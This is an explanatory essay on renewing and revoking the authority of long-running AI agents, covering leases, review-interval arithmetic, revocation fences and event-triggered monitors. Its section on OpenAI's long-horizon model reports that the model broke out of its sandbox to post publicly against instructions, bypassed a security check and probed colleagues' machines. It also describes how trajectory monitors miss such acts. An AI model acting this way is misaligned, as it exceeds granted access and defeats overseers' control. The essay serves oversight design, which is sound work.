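# Renewing the authority of long-running AI agents: scheduled and event-triggered re-authorization

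## What it means to renew an AI agent's authority

An AI agent is a software system, today usually running on a large language model, that produces text and also takes actions, such as placing orders, sending emails, editing files and booking flights. Its principal is the person or body it acts for, who can give or withdraw its authority. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of a goal and the powers and limits that go with it. Each approval lasts for a term, which is either a period of time or a number of actions. Re-authorization, or renewal, is a fresh decision by a principal that the agent may continue. If the term ends without renewal, the agent's authority lapses.

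Renewal starts to matter when an agent works for days and nobody watches each step. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts delegated tasks by duration, from sub-routines that finish at once to processes that run for days or weeks. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 programming model, for long-running, project-scale work; the model condenses its earlier work so that it can continue past the amount of text it can hold at once. Neither source measures how long agents in ordinary use run before a person looks at them. A company can also turn short runs into a long one by restarting the agent each morning under the same instruction, and the effect for the principal is much the same.

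In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys £40 million of supplies a year and gives an agent a one-year mandate to cut that bill by 10 per cent. The agent places about 60 orders a day and needs no approval for orders up to £50,000. The person who wrote the mandate forgot about the reserve stock of gloves, saline and ventilator parts kept for a bad winter or a missed delivery. This stock costs money and nobody uses it in an ordinary week, so the agent stops replacing items that expire. The bill falls, and the group is on course for the 10 per cent cut it asked for.

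The £50,000 limit helps very little here. Sixty orders a day comes to about 22,000 a year, so the average order is worth around £1,800. The limit is about 27 times that, so a person will rarely see an order. Even a much lower limit would miss the problem, because the harm comes from orders that the agent does not place, and these never reach a person for approval.

### How an approval goes stale

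The hospital's agent breaks no rule, unlike the agents that attract much of the public concern. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, for instance, discussed a revision of OpenAI's rules for its models in the context of an autonomous agent that, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hospital agent's approval reflects what the principal knew and wanted on the day they gave it, and such an approval can become outdated in four ways.

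The goal may have been wrong from the start, as it was in the hospital. A more competent agent then does more harm, because it empties the store room sooner. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from the study of organizations, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone in current AI systems, and that a model complies with any instruction that does not trigger a hard prohibition. An instruction to spend less on supplies would not trigger one, so the model would follow it.

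A goal that was right when it was set can become outdated when circumstances change. Suppose an agent's mandate, set in January, requires it to keep four weeks of reserve stock, a sensible figure at the time. In May, the only factory making a certain catheter shuts. In June, the agent still keeps four weeks of stock, though the people who chose that figure would now want twelve.

The agent itself may change. OpenAI notes that when it withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so a user who had come to trust one model was now dealing with another. Such changes can also be accidental. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and unintentionally shortened it on a third, which it restored on 4 February. The agent may also lose access to earlier text. OpenAI's *Model Spec*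 (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, says that a ChatGPT conversation can grow so long that the model no longer processes all of it, and the user may not know which parts it has lost. Recent and relevant text is kept first, so a limit set in the first week may well survive, but the principal has no easy way of telling.

An agent's commitments also accumulate. By autumn the hospital's agent may have signed three-year contracts with cheaper suppliers, dropped the old ones and given up the lease on a warehouse. Each step was within its authority, but together they raise the exit cost, which is the cost of stopping the agent now and winding up what it has begun. A principal who approved something like an experiment in January now has an arrangement that is hard to undo.

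A good enough agent could spot a problem for itself and ask about it, but only if the problem is one it can see. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revised Spec on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says it wants models to understand human intentions and values so that they can exercise judgement where their instructions run out. If such an agent noticed that the stock of saline had halved, it might well write to the purchasing director, which would be very useful. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The hospital's agent might reasonably assume that some other department looks after emergencies.

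Renewal also has to be the principal's own decision. Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. An agent with better judgement can ask the principal better questions, but the principal still has to answer them.

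### Lapse and the other ways of keeping control

People easily confuse renewal with several other controls. The table compares them, using the hospital's purchasing director as the person in charge.

| Control | When a person decides | In the hospital | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled renewal | After a set time or number of actions | The director reviews the whole mandate each quarter | The authority lapses |
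| Event-triggered renewal | When a set condition occurs, such as a spending limit, an irreversible step or a change in the agent | The software supplier replaces the model behind the agent | The agent stops at the event |
| Approval of single actions | Before one particular action | Someone signs off an order above £50,000 | That order waits and the mandate runs on |
| Monitoring | At no fixed point; it supplies information | A screen shows spending against target | The work continues |
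| Revocation | When the principal chooses to end the mandate early | The director withdraws the agent's access | The work continues |

They differ most in the last column. Under monitoring and revocation, the agent continues by default unless a person notices something, decides that it is serious and acts. Renewal makes the mandate lapse if the principal does not respond, whether because they are satisfied, on holiday or in a new job. This matters in a long mandate because the director who set it up may have moved on by month eight, and her successor may not know that the agent exists.

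Approving a single action is narrower than renewing an agent's authority, though both require a person to say yes. A reviewer who checks each order decides only whether that order should go out. She can do that sixty times a day without once asking whether the hospital should be cutting its bill in this way.

Letting an agent's authority lapse by default can do more damage than letting it continue. In the hospital example, if the director is ill on the day the term ends, the agent stops ordering, and wards with no reserve run short within days. The hospital group would need to arrange a handover beforehand. The agent might, for instance, repeat last month's routine orders for a fortnight, with no new suppliers or contracts, while a human buyer takes over. Lapse is the better default where an unneeded halt would do less harm than an unwanted continuation, and a handover like this reduces the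 harm of a halt.

### The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI added a rule on agents' autonomy to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, in connection with the release of ChatGPT Agent. It compared the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work for a client. The 27 October 2025 version places the rule at root level, the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it.

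OpenAI says an agent must sometimes act alone because confirming every step would often be impractical, but the agent and the user must then share a clear scope of autonomy. That scope must specify which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money or time spent, or access to data), how to trade those side effects off where relevant, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. The scope can come from a product's design, as with a coding assistant whose users understand what it may edit, or from a negotiation at the start of a task.

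Once the user and the agent have agreed on a scope, the agent must stay strictly within it, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the task can't be done within that scope, or a wider one would give a much better result, the agent must notify the user and ask for approval. OpenAI wants scopes narrow enough to limit surprises, but warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could lead them to approve everything out of habit.

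OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form that the platform can check, enforce and audit. The suggested fields are the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and additional details in free text. Although this record is only recommended, every scope must have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant must stop acting until it has confirmation of a new scope, so its authority is renewed on a schedule and lapses by default.

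The rule also covers any helper an agent hands work to, whether a sub-agent or an outside party, and any sub-agents further down the line. The agent must hold them all to its own scope, and later changes to that scope, including a request to stop work, bind them too. Otherwise an agent's authority could run out while a helper it had started kept spending. OpenAI also lists spawning sub-agents among high-risk activities, along with hacking, deception, resource acquisition and self-modification, and prohibits all of these without explicit authorization.

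In the worked example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and to book everything through a saved travel account. The user mentions no budget or booking deadline. In the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant supplies a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for completing all reservations before it books anything. It also states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. The agent therefore drafts the mandate and the principal approves it. This is convenient, and probably harmless for a trip, but it means the principal mainly considers the questions the agent raises.

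The 24-hour limit sets both the deadline for finishing the task and the moment the agent's authority ends. One time can serve both purposes for a hotel booking, but a long mandate needs a separate time for each. The same record for the hospital would list the ordering system as the allowed tool, a year from today as the latest time, a maximum cost of £36 million with approval for any order above £50,000, and "cut the bill by 10 per cent" as the additional details. The record would be complete and include a timer, but the reserve stock would be as exposed as before. A timer set for the last day of that year satisfies the wording of the rule but gives the hospital group no occasion to check on the agent before then.

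OpenAI has since replaced this text. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates deal largely with teenage users and mention no change to the autonomy rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), citing the changelog, reports that the October 2026 revision moved the neighbouring rule, on controlling and communicating side effects, to user level, with clearer guidance on authorization. Users can explicitly override rules at that level. Infobae also reports that OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. thezvi regrets the move, but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it changes nothing in practice, and welcomes a new section requiring models to actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down. The same comparison shows a new note against getting round restrictions through delegation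 or indirect action, which is relevant to the helpers.

According to *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the new version keeps the London trip with its limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and still bans crossing those limits for the user's own good. The article does not mention the shutdown timer, so it is safest to cite the timer as a rule of the 2025 text. Clubic also describes a case closer to the hospital's, in which an event interrupts a standing permission without ending it. A model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 must still stop if a condition concerning the bank details is met.

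OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is partly a target, that production models do not yet fully reflect it, and that it covers the model but leaves out much of the product around it. CNA reports a similar admission about the October revision. To measure compliance, OpenAI gives a model a conversation, samples its response, and has an automated grader score that response from 1 to 7 against the Spec. This test can catch an agent that starts booking flights without agreeing a budget, but it is a poor way to learn whether an agent stops when its time runs out on the third day, unless the testers write a long simulated run into the conversation. None of this shows that any product keeps the suggested record or enforces the timer. Enforcement by the product matters because a model that has learned to stop must first detect that its time is up, while a platform can block the model's requests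 after a set hour even if the model misses the deadline.

### What the rule leaves open

OpenAI requires a timer but doesn't specify its length. Twenty-four hours suits a hotel booking, but the 2025 text gives no method for using that to set a term for a year of purchasing.

The passage on autonomy also doesn't specify what the principal must see before confirming a new scope. Its two worked examples, the London trip and a coding assistant that repairs a memory leak, both finish before any term has run out, so neither shows a renewal. The closest guidance is the rule on side effects, under which an agent planning irreversible actions may need to document clearly what it has done, explain how to reverse it, and keep its work legible to those with authority to intervene. But such documentation is a self-report, and the hospital's agent could honestly report that it had placed orders, saved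 money and come close to its target, without mentioning the store room unless someone had thought to ask about it.

Under the 2025 text, the original user or developer must approve any change to an agent's scope. This makes it clear who holds authority and prevents a third party from quietly extending the agent's powers. But it also gives the review to the person most likely to repeat the original mistake. Someone who forgot the reserve stock in January is likely to overlook it again when reading the report in June.

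A principal also may not be able to hold herself to a term she has chosen. In one example in the revised Spec, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model checks whether they want to make an exception and places the order if they confirm. A later instruction outranks an earlier one from the same source. thezvi accepts this as a valid choice but thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make their commitments a nuisance to undo. Likewise, if a later instruction always wins, a director who carefully chose a strict quarterly review for renewing an agent's authority can waive it when she is busy.

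Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its counterpart to the Spec a constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On a long task, OpenAI's approach would presumably rely more on an agreed limit to decide when the agent stops, and Anthropic's more on the model's own sense that it should check with someone. Judgement can respond to things nobody listed, such as a half-empty store room, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will have checked by the end of March.

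Tomašev and colleagues put more weight on events. They want the parties to agree on monitoring before work begins, including how often the agent reports progress and whether the delegator or an outside contractor inspects the data directly. They consider a fixed plan insufficient for long or uncertain tasks, and they list events that should prompt a delegator to reconsider who does the work and how. External triggers include the delegator changing or canceling the task, a resource failing or becoming more expensive, a more urgent job arriving, and a security system flagging something harmful. Internal ones include an agent performing poorly, exceeding its budget, producing something that fails a check, or not responding. Drawing on organization theory, they also argue that rigid verification suits stable conditions, while in uncertain ones people should intervene as needed.

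In that cycle, work continues until a trigger fires, and none of the triggers would fire in the hospital case. Nobody has changed the task, because nobody has seen what is wrong with it. The agent is responsive, under budget and ahead of target, and its results pass any check against the goal it received. A trigger on low reserve stock would have caught the problem, but anyone who thought of that trigger would have protected the stock in the original mandate. A scheduled review does not require anyone to have foreseen the fault, though the reviewer still has to look at more than the savings.

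## How often to renew: expiring credentials and the cost of review

OpenAI's 2025 rule required a shutdown timer but set no length for it. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s, because a machine on a network may hold an outdated permission. One standard solution is the lease, a right that expires at a set time unless the holder gets an extension.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed time-limited leases for shared files. A workstation that often reads a file keeps its own copy to avoid asking the central server each time, but the copy becomes wrong if somebody changes the original. Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy freely, and nobody can change the file without its approval. When the lease expires, the workstation must ask the server again. If the workstation crashes and can't approve a change, the server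 waits for the lease to expire before allowing it, so the crash delays other users by ten seconds at most.

Shorter leases require more extension requests but reduce the wait when a holder crashes. Using file traffic from a research operating system called V, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut checking messages to 10 per cent of their level without leases. Total server traffic would be only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expired, so a very short lease was nearly as efficient as a permanent one. But this depended on extensions being quick. Extending a lease in V took a message lasting milliseconds, while a purchasing director's review takes hours.

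Leases also depend on clocks, because a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a right after it has expired on the server. Gray and Cheriton point out that a machine that requests extensions in advance will keep renewing its leases even when idle. Their design copes with crashes and lost messages, but not with a machine that stays in contact and misbehaves. The hospital's agent would stay in contact and always renew on time. An expiring credential limits such an agent only if someone else decides whether to extend it.

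### Time limits and action limits

Automatic extension is still useful for making a withdrawal take effect. Suppose the director withdraws the agent's authority at nine o'clock, but suppliers' systems will accept its credential until ten. The agent can go on ordering for an hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares two limits on what an agent can do in this gap. With a timed lease, the limit is the agent's speed multiplied by the time left on the lease. A counted lease allows *n* actions before the agent must contact the authority for a new credential, so the agent can take at most *n* actions after the withdrawal, however fast it works.

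A one-hour lease lets an agent take up to 7,200 actions after its authority is withdrawn if it works at 2 actions a second, and up to 360,000 at 100 a second. A credential that expires after 500 actions allows at most 500 at either speed. The faster agent would reach that limit in five seconds, too quickly for a person to handle the renewals, so a server has to check automatically whether the authority still stands. If each check takes as long as one action, checking every 50 actions adds 2 per cent to the work, and checking every 10 adds 10 per cent. At a steady 100 actions a second, a five-second lease would give the same protection as the 500-action limit, but setting an action limit doesn't require knowing the agent's speed beforehand.

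Parakhin simulated both limits along with two other methods. In one, the authority broadcasts the withdrawal, and agents keep acting until the message reaches them. In the other, each agent periodically checks whether its authorization is still valid. The simulator measures time in ticks, which can represent any length of time. Each figure below is the average of ten runs.

| Simulated case | Broadcast | Checks at intervals | Timed lease | Action count |
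|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent taking 100 actions a tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 50 (count of 50) |
| Payment agents in a three-level chain | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 (120 ticks) | 32.3 (count of 60) |
| Agents that suddenly speed up | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 (3,000 ticks) | 16.0 (count of 100) |

*Average number of actions after the authority was withdrawn, from Parakhin's simulations.*

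The sales figures for the two leases follow from the settings, since 100 actions a tick for 60 ticks is 6,000, so the 120-fold gap between the lease and the count would change with other settings. In the third case, no lease could expire because the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300.

The payment chain is more informative. The count did slightly worse there than the timed lease and varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.0 against 2.6. The timing of the withdrawal helped the lease, which had only 20 of its 120 ticks left. The result also reflects the fact, which Parakhin acknowledges, that the bound of *n* applies to each permission separately. If an agent starts ten sub-agents with a count of 500 each, together they can take 5,000 actions after the withdrawal.

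A shared count can keep agents from jointly exceeding a limit that each of them obeys. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both obey their limits, and the principal gets two items. A retry after a timeout can have the same effect if the first purchase went through. The proposed system therefore checks the task's remaining total and reserves part of it in one indivisible step before each purchase, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists limits on combined actions among the main remaining gaps.

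The hospital's agent is slow by these standards. At 60 orders a day, a one-hour lease would let it place two or three more orders after a withdrawal. A count of 500 orders would last about eight days and cover some £900,000 of average orders, or £25 million if every order reached the £50,000 limit. As Parakhin says, a count restricts the number of actions and not the damage each can do. Unlike a time limit, a count also runs down only when the agent acts, so failing to replace saline uses none of it. A long mandate therefore needs both a time limit and a count, with authority ending when either runs out.

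### The cheapest interval between reviews

An automatic check can detect that the director has withdrawn the agent's authority, but it doesn't help her decide whether to withdraw it. For that she has to review the mandate, and her time costs money. A simple model balances this cost against the harm that accumulates between reviews.

Suppose a review costs *c*, faults begin at random at a rate of *r* a day, and each fault does harm *h* a day until a review finds it. If reviews are *T* days apart, they cost *c*/*T* a day. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it runs for *T*/2 days and does *hT*/2 of harm. The average daily cost is

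*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest cost at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

If a review costs £200, a fault occurs every hundred days on average (*r* = 0.01) and a fault does £1,000 of harm a day, the best interval is √40, or 6.3 days. The hospital group would then spend about £32 a day on reviews and lose about £32 a day to faults, £63 in all. The daily total would be £205 with daily reviews and about £450 with quarterly reviews, nearly all of the latter from harm. With the other numbers unchanged, quarterly reviews would be cheapest only if a fault did about £5 of harm a day, or if a review cost about £40,000.

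Nobody will know *r* or *h* accurately, but rough estimates are good enough. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of *r* that is four times too high only halves the interval, and halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by a quarter. The director therefore needs to know whether to review weekly or yearly, but the difference between six days and eight matters little. This interval is for one agent, though, and a director with thirty agents would face nearly five reviews a day.

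The same square root appears in a formula that John Young published in 1974 for how often a long computation should save its state. His interval is √(2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). In the hospital example, a £200 review costs as much as 0.2 days of harm, and faults are 100 days apart, which again gives √40. A crashed computer usually stops, so its operator knows something has gone wrong, whereas a fault in a mandate can continue for months while the agent appears to be working well.

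So far the model assumes that every review finds every fault. Suppose instead that each review catches a given fault with probability *p*. It then takes 1/*p* reviews on average to find one. The first comes after half an interval and the others after a full interval each, so the fault runs for *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) days, and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*p* − 1/2)))

At *p* = 0.2 this is 2.1 days. The director reviews three times as often as before, yet a fault now lasts 9.5 days on average instead of 3.2, and the total cost triples to about £190 a day. The total would be the same with a £1,800 review that never misses, held every 19 days, or a £600 review that catches half the faults, held every 6.3 days. When the catch rate is poor, it can be worth paying several times as much for a better review before paying for more reviews.

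Some evidence from AI agents supports checking part-way through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model that places checks to minimise the time a task takes, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time. Because the test compared the model's checks with a single final check, the result supports intermediate checking in general more than the model's exact spacing. Agent tasks of this kind often last 10 to 30 minutes, far less than a year of purchasing.

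### Where the formula fails

The model assumes that faults begin at random and at a constant rate, and that each does the same harm every day until a review finds it. It also assumes that a missed fault has the same chance of discovery at the next review, and that the principal cares only about average cost.

Even the first assumption fails in the hospital. The reserve stock was missing from the mandate on the first day, so the fault will run for the whole first interval instead of starting halfway through it. This is a reason to hold the first review early. The rate can also differ from one run to another. In *Cadence* (2026), a second AI model inspected a coding agent's work at fixed intervals on 300 software problems. The best interval differed between the 145 problems the agent could solve unaided and the 155 it could not. The second model gave advice and did not renew authority, but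 the result suggests changing the interval as evidence comes in about how the work is going.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the model. If the agent signs a bad three-year contract, the loss, *L*, occurs at signing. Such losses add *rL* to the daily cost whatever the review interval, so reviewing more often doesn't reduce them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. For a contract, that means an event-triggered stop before the agent signs.

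Harm may also accelerate. Suppose a fault does no harm at first, but its daily harm grows by £1,000 each day. The best interval is then the cube root of 3*c*/(*r* × £1,000), or 3.9 days. Choosing the wrong interval also costs more, since doubling the best one raises the total cost by two-thirds instead of a quarter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the share of actions to review, in a model where errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and over 90 per cent when the expected harm is 80 per cent of that cost. If errors did not spread, the cheapest policy in both cases would be no review. The hospital's harm is more abrupt than in either model, because an emptying store room costs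 almost nothing until a delivery fails.

The catch rate may fall as reviews become more frequent, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose a director catches every fault when she reviews every ten days, half of them when she reviews every five, and a tenth when she reviews daily. A fault then lasts 5 days on average with ten-day reviews, 7.5 days with five-day reviews and 9.5 days with daily ones. In this example, reviewing more often takes more work and finds faults later. Real reviewers may not tire this quickly, and anyone using the formula would need a catch rate measured at the interval they intend to use.

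Some faults won't show up in any review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by checking outputs alone. If the director sees only a savings report, she can approve the hospital's mandate every week for a year and never learn about the store room. When *p* is zero, reviews achieve nothing at any interval, even though the formula gives ever shorter intervals as *p* falls towards zero.

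This makes a measured catch rate hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers find half of the faults that testers plant. If each fault has an even chance of being found at every review, the best interval is 3.7 days. If instead half the faults are obvious and the other half are impossible to see in the material the reviewer receives, reviews catch only the obvious half, and the best interval is 8.9 days. In this second case, the hospital group should spend its money on showing the director more, beginning with a count of the stock. Testers can tell the cases apart by giving a missed fault to the same reviewer again with the same kind of report.

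### Stopping work in progress

When a term ends without renewal, blocking the agent's own requests is fairly easy. But by then the agent may have placed an order in a supplier's queue, scheduled a job for Monday and given a sub-agent separate credentials. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The controller receives confirmation of cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and detects that its process has exited, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

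Their protocol closes this gap in two steps. First, a cut retires the old authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. Then a fence at each point where an action takes effect, such as the system that commits a payment, rejects anything that still relies on the old authority. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a local program that had already scheduled an action. The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with a cut but no fence. In both runs with a cut and a fence, the system rejected it. The system also rejected the action after a restart, and when a second process had loaded its records before the cut. These cases were among 17, all of which came out as expected. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they involved no outside supplier or cloud service, so they don't show that a hospital's suppliers would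 support it.

A supplier may provide no way to install a fence or to ask what is still outstanding. Zhu and Wang therefore allow three verdicts: the old authority can cause nothing further, it still can, or nobody can tell. Waiting does not turn the third verdict into the first. A lease's expiry counts as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy, its possible error is known and the expiry covers any work the agent passed on. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties sub-agents' credentials to a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the agent above them. Zhu and Wang consider such credentials useful for limiting how long authority outlives a lost controller, but the credentials don't affect an order that a supplier has already accepted.

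Renewal can also restart old work. *Nexus* (2026) queued the same command on an Android device in six pairs of trials. With a valid credential, all six commands completed. When the server had replaced the credential, none completed until someone paired the device with the server again, which let the original commands resume. Those commands were set to expire after two minutes, but an order without an expiry date could stay queued when the agent's authority lapsed in March and go out when the director renewed it in June, even though she had changed the agent's limits by then.

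*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. Every request carries the number in force when it was approved, and the enforcement system rejects any request whose number is out of date. The number changes only when the authority changes, so a renewal on the same terms would not invalidate queued requests. A hospital group that wanted old orders to expire anyway would have to give each one its own time limit.

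The principal must also decide what the agent may do during a review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if the agent continues to act, a rejection may arrive after other work already depends on the disputed step. In the hospital, the review should therefore finish before the term ends. If it runs late, the agent can fall back on the two weeks of routine orders the group arranged in advance. This fallback needs its own mandate because the main one has lapsed. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue after a cut if it moves to a separate, current authority that is sufficient by itself and the move does not widen what the work can do.

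None of this undoes what the agent has already done. Zhu and Wang record actions that took effect before the fence and treat any compensation as a separate task that needs its own authorization. If the agent ordered £40,000 of gloves an hour before its authority lapsed, it can no longer cancel the order, so the hospital group must already have named someone who can.

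## Stopping on events: OpenAI's long-running model in 2026

An event-triggered stop works only if someone has decided in advance which events should cause it. OpenAI found that controls on single actions were not enough for a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused the model, rebuilt its safeguards and let staff use it again. The account is OpenAI's own and mentions no outside check.

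### What the model did

The general-purpose model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model soon did things it had not done in tests before its release.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead it followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its working environment should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other contestants had already read it. Six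 successive record entries cite the submission, though the leak seems to have done little harm.

In another case, the model discovered that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to get them, and when a security check blocked it, it bypassed the check. It was open about this in its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether the user read those comments at the time.

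OpenAI concluded that its usual controls, which block forbidden actions and prompt the user about sensitive ones, were too narrow. A series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to an outcome the user would never have approved.

OpenAI then paused internal use of the model. This was a revocation, since the company mentions no preset condition that would have ended the model's access automatically.

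During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done in a session. The largest change for renewal was a monitor that checks the whole course of a session (its trajectory) for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

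That makes the pause a small event-triggered renewal. But it leaves the decision to the person who wants the task finished, and the risk may fall on other people. The contest entry affected the other contestants, who had no say in whether the session continued.

### What OpenAI measured

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. It gives three examples of missed actions. The model started a helper session with wider permissions than the job needed. It explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but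 the command timed out. The second and third actions were mild partly because they failed, which is a weak reason for calling them minor.

OpenAI doesn't report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate, how many sessions it replayed, how many people had used the model or how long the pause lasted. As it acknowledges, a replayed model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so a replay without incident doesn't prove that the safeguards worked. The replays also tested the safeguards on the failures that had prompted them, and a new kind of failure might be harder to catch.

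OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only what the company noticed during a short period of limited use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still list real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in a running agent among the subjects needing work in their international statement of research priorities for AI safety.

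### Choosing what should stop the agent

The hospital group already has a simple trigger, which sends any order above £50,000 to a person. But the agent could place 40 orders of £45,000 each, worth £1.8 million in total, without reaching that limit. It might do this to get a supplier's discount on orders of that size, with no intent to evade the limit.

The principal has to choose which orders count towards a cumulative limit. Suppose the group allows £250,000 a month with any one supplier. If all 40 orders go to the same supplier in one month, the agent must stop at the sixth, which would bring the total to £270,000. If it divides them equally among eight suppliers, each gets £225,000 and the agent never has to stop. A limit on the group's total spending might not help either, because the group normally spends about £3.3 million a month and £1.8 million of mid-sized orders could fit within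 that. The ordering system would have to keep running totals by supplier, by product and for the whole group.

Irreversible steps need a stop even when they cost little, and they may be rare enough to make this practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on its Claude models. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 5,000 actions a day would still stop 40 times a day. Claude classified the actions and could look at each one only in isolation, so the figure misses steps that a principal could undo one by one but not all together, such as the hospital agent's gradual move away from its old suppliers.

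Contact with outsiders is another useful trigger, and it would have covered the contest entry at OpenAI. The model had already been told to post only internally, so the stop would have had to come from something it couldn't override. The hospital needs a narrower trigger, because its purchasing agent writes to suppliers all day and stopping it at every message would amount to approving every order. The group could instead stop the agent before its first order with a new supplier, or before any contract longer than a year.

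Departure from the plan is harder to define, but a crude numerical rule might have saved the reserve stock. Suppose the hospital group normally buys 10,000 bags of saline a month, 2,500 of them to replace expired reserve bags. When the agent stops replacing these, purchases fall to 7,500. A rule could stop the agent whenever purchases of any item differ by more than 20 per cent from the same month a year earlier. This would catch the missing saline even if whoever wrote the rule had never thought about reserves. The rule has to react to falls as well as rises, and it has to count bags rather than pounds spent, because the group asked for lower prices. A missed forecast or a change in the agent can also serve as a trigger.

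OpenAI's monitor deals with departures that no single number would reveal, but it would probably miss the departure in the hospital case, because the agent there doesn't bypass any restriction.

### How many alarms would be false

A monitor that has to interpret an agent's behaviour will sometimes be wrong. If harmful sessions are rare, most of its alarms may be false even when the monitor is accurate.

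Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 4.5 per cent of its 2,093 alerts point to harmful sessions.

Such a monitor is still useful, because a flagged session is about 45 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. If reviewing each alert takes ten minutes, people spend about 3.7 hours for every harmful session the monitor catches. That is little time to spend if the agent could have signed a ruinous contract, but a lot if it would only have cluttered a test folder.

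The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the monitor.

| Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 0 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 5 | 200 | 32% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 500 | 14% |

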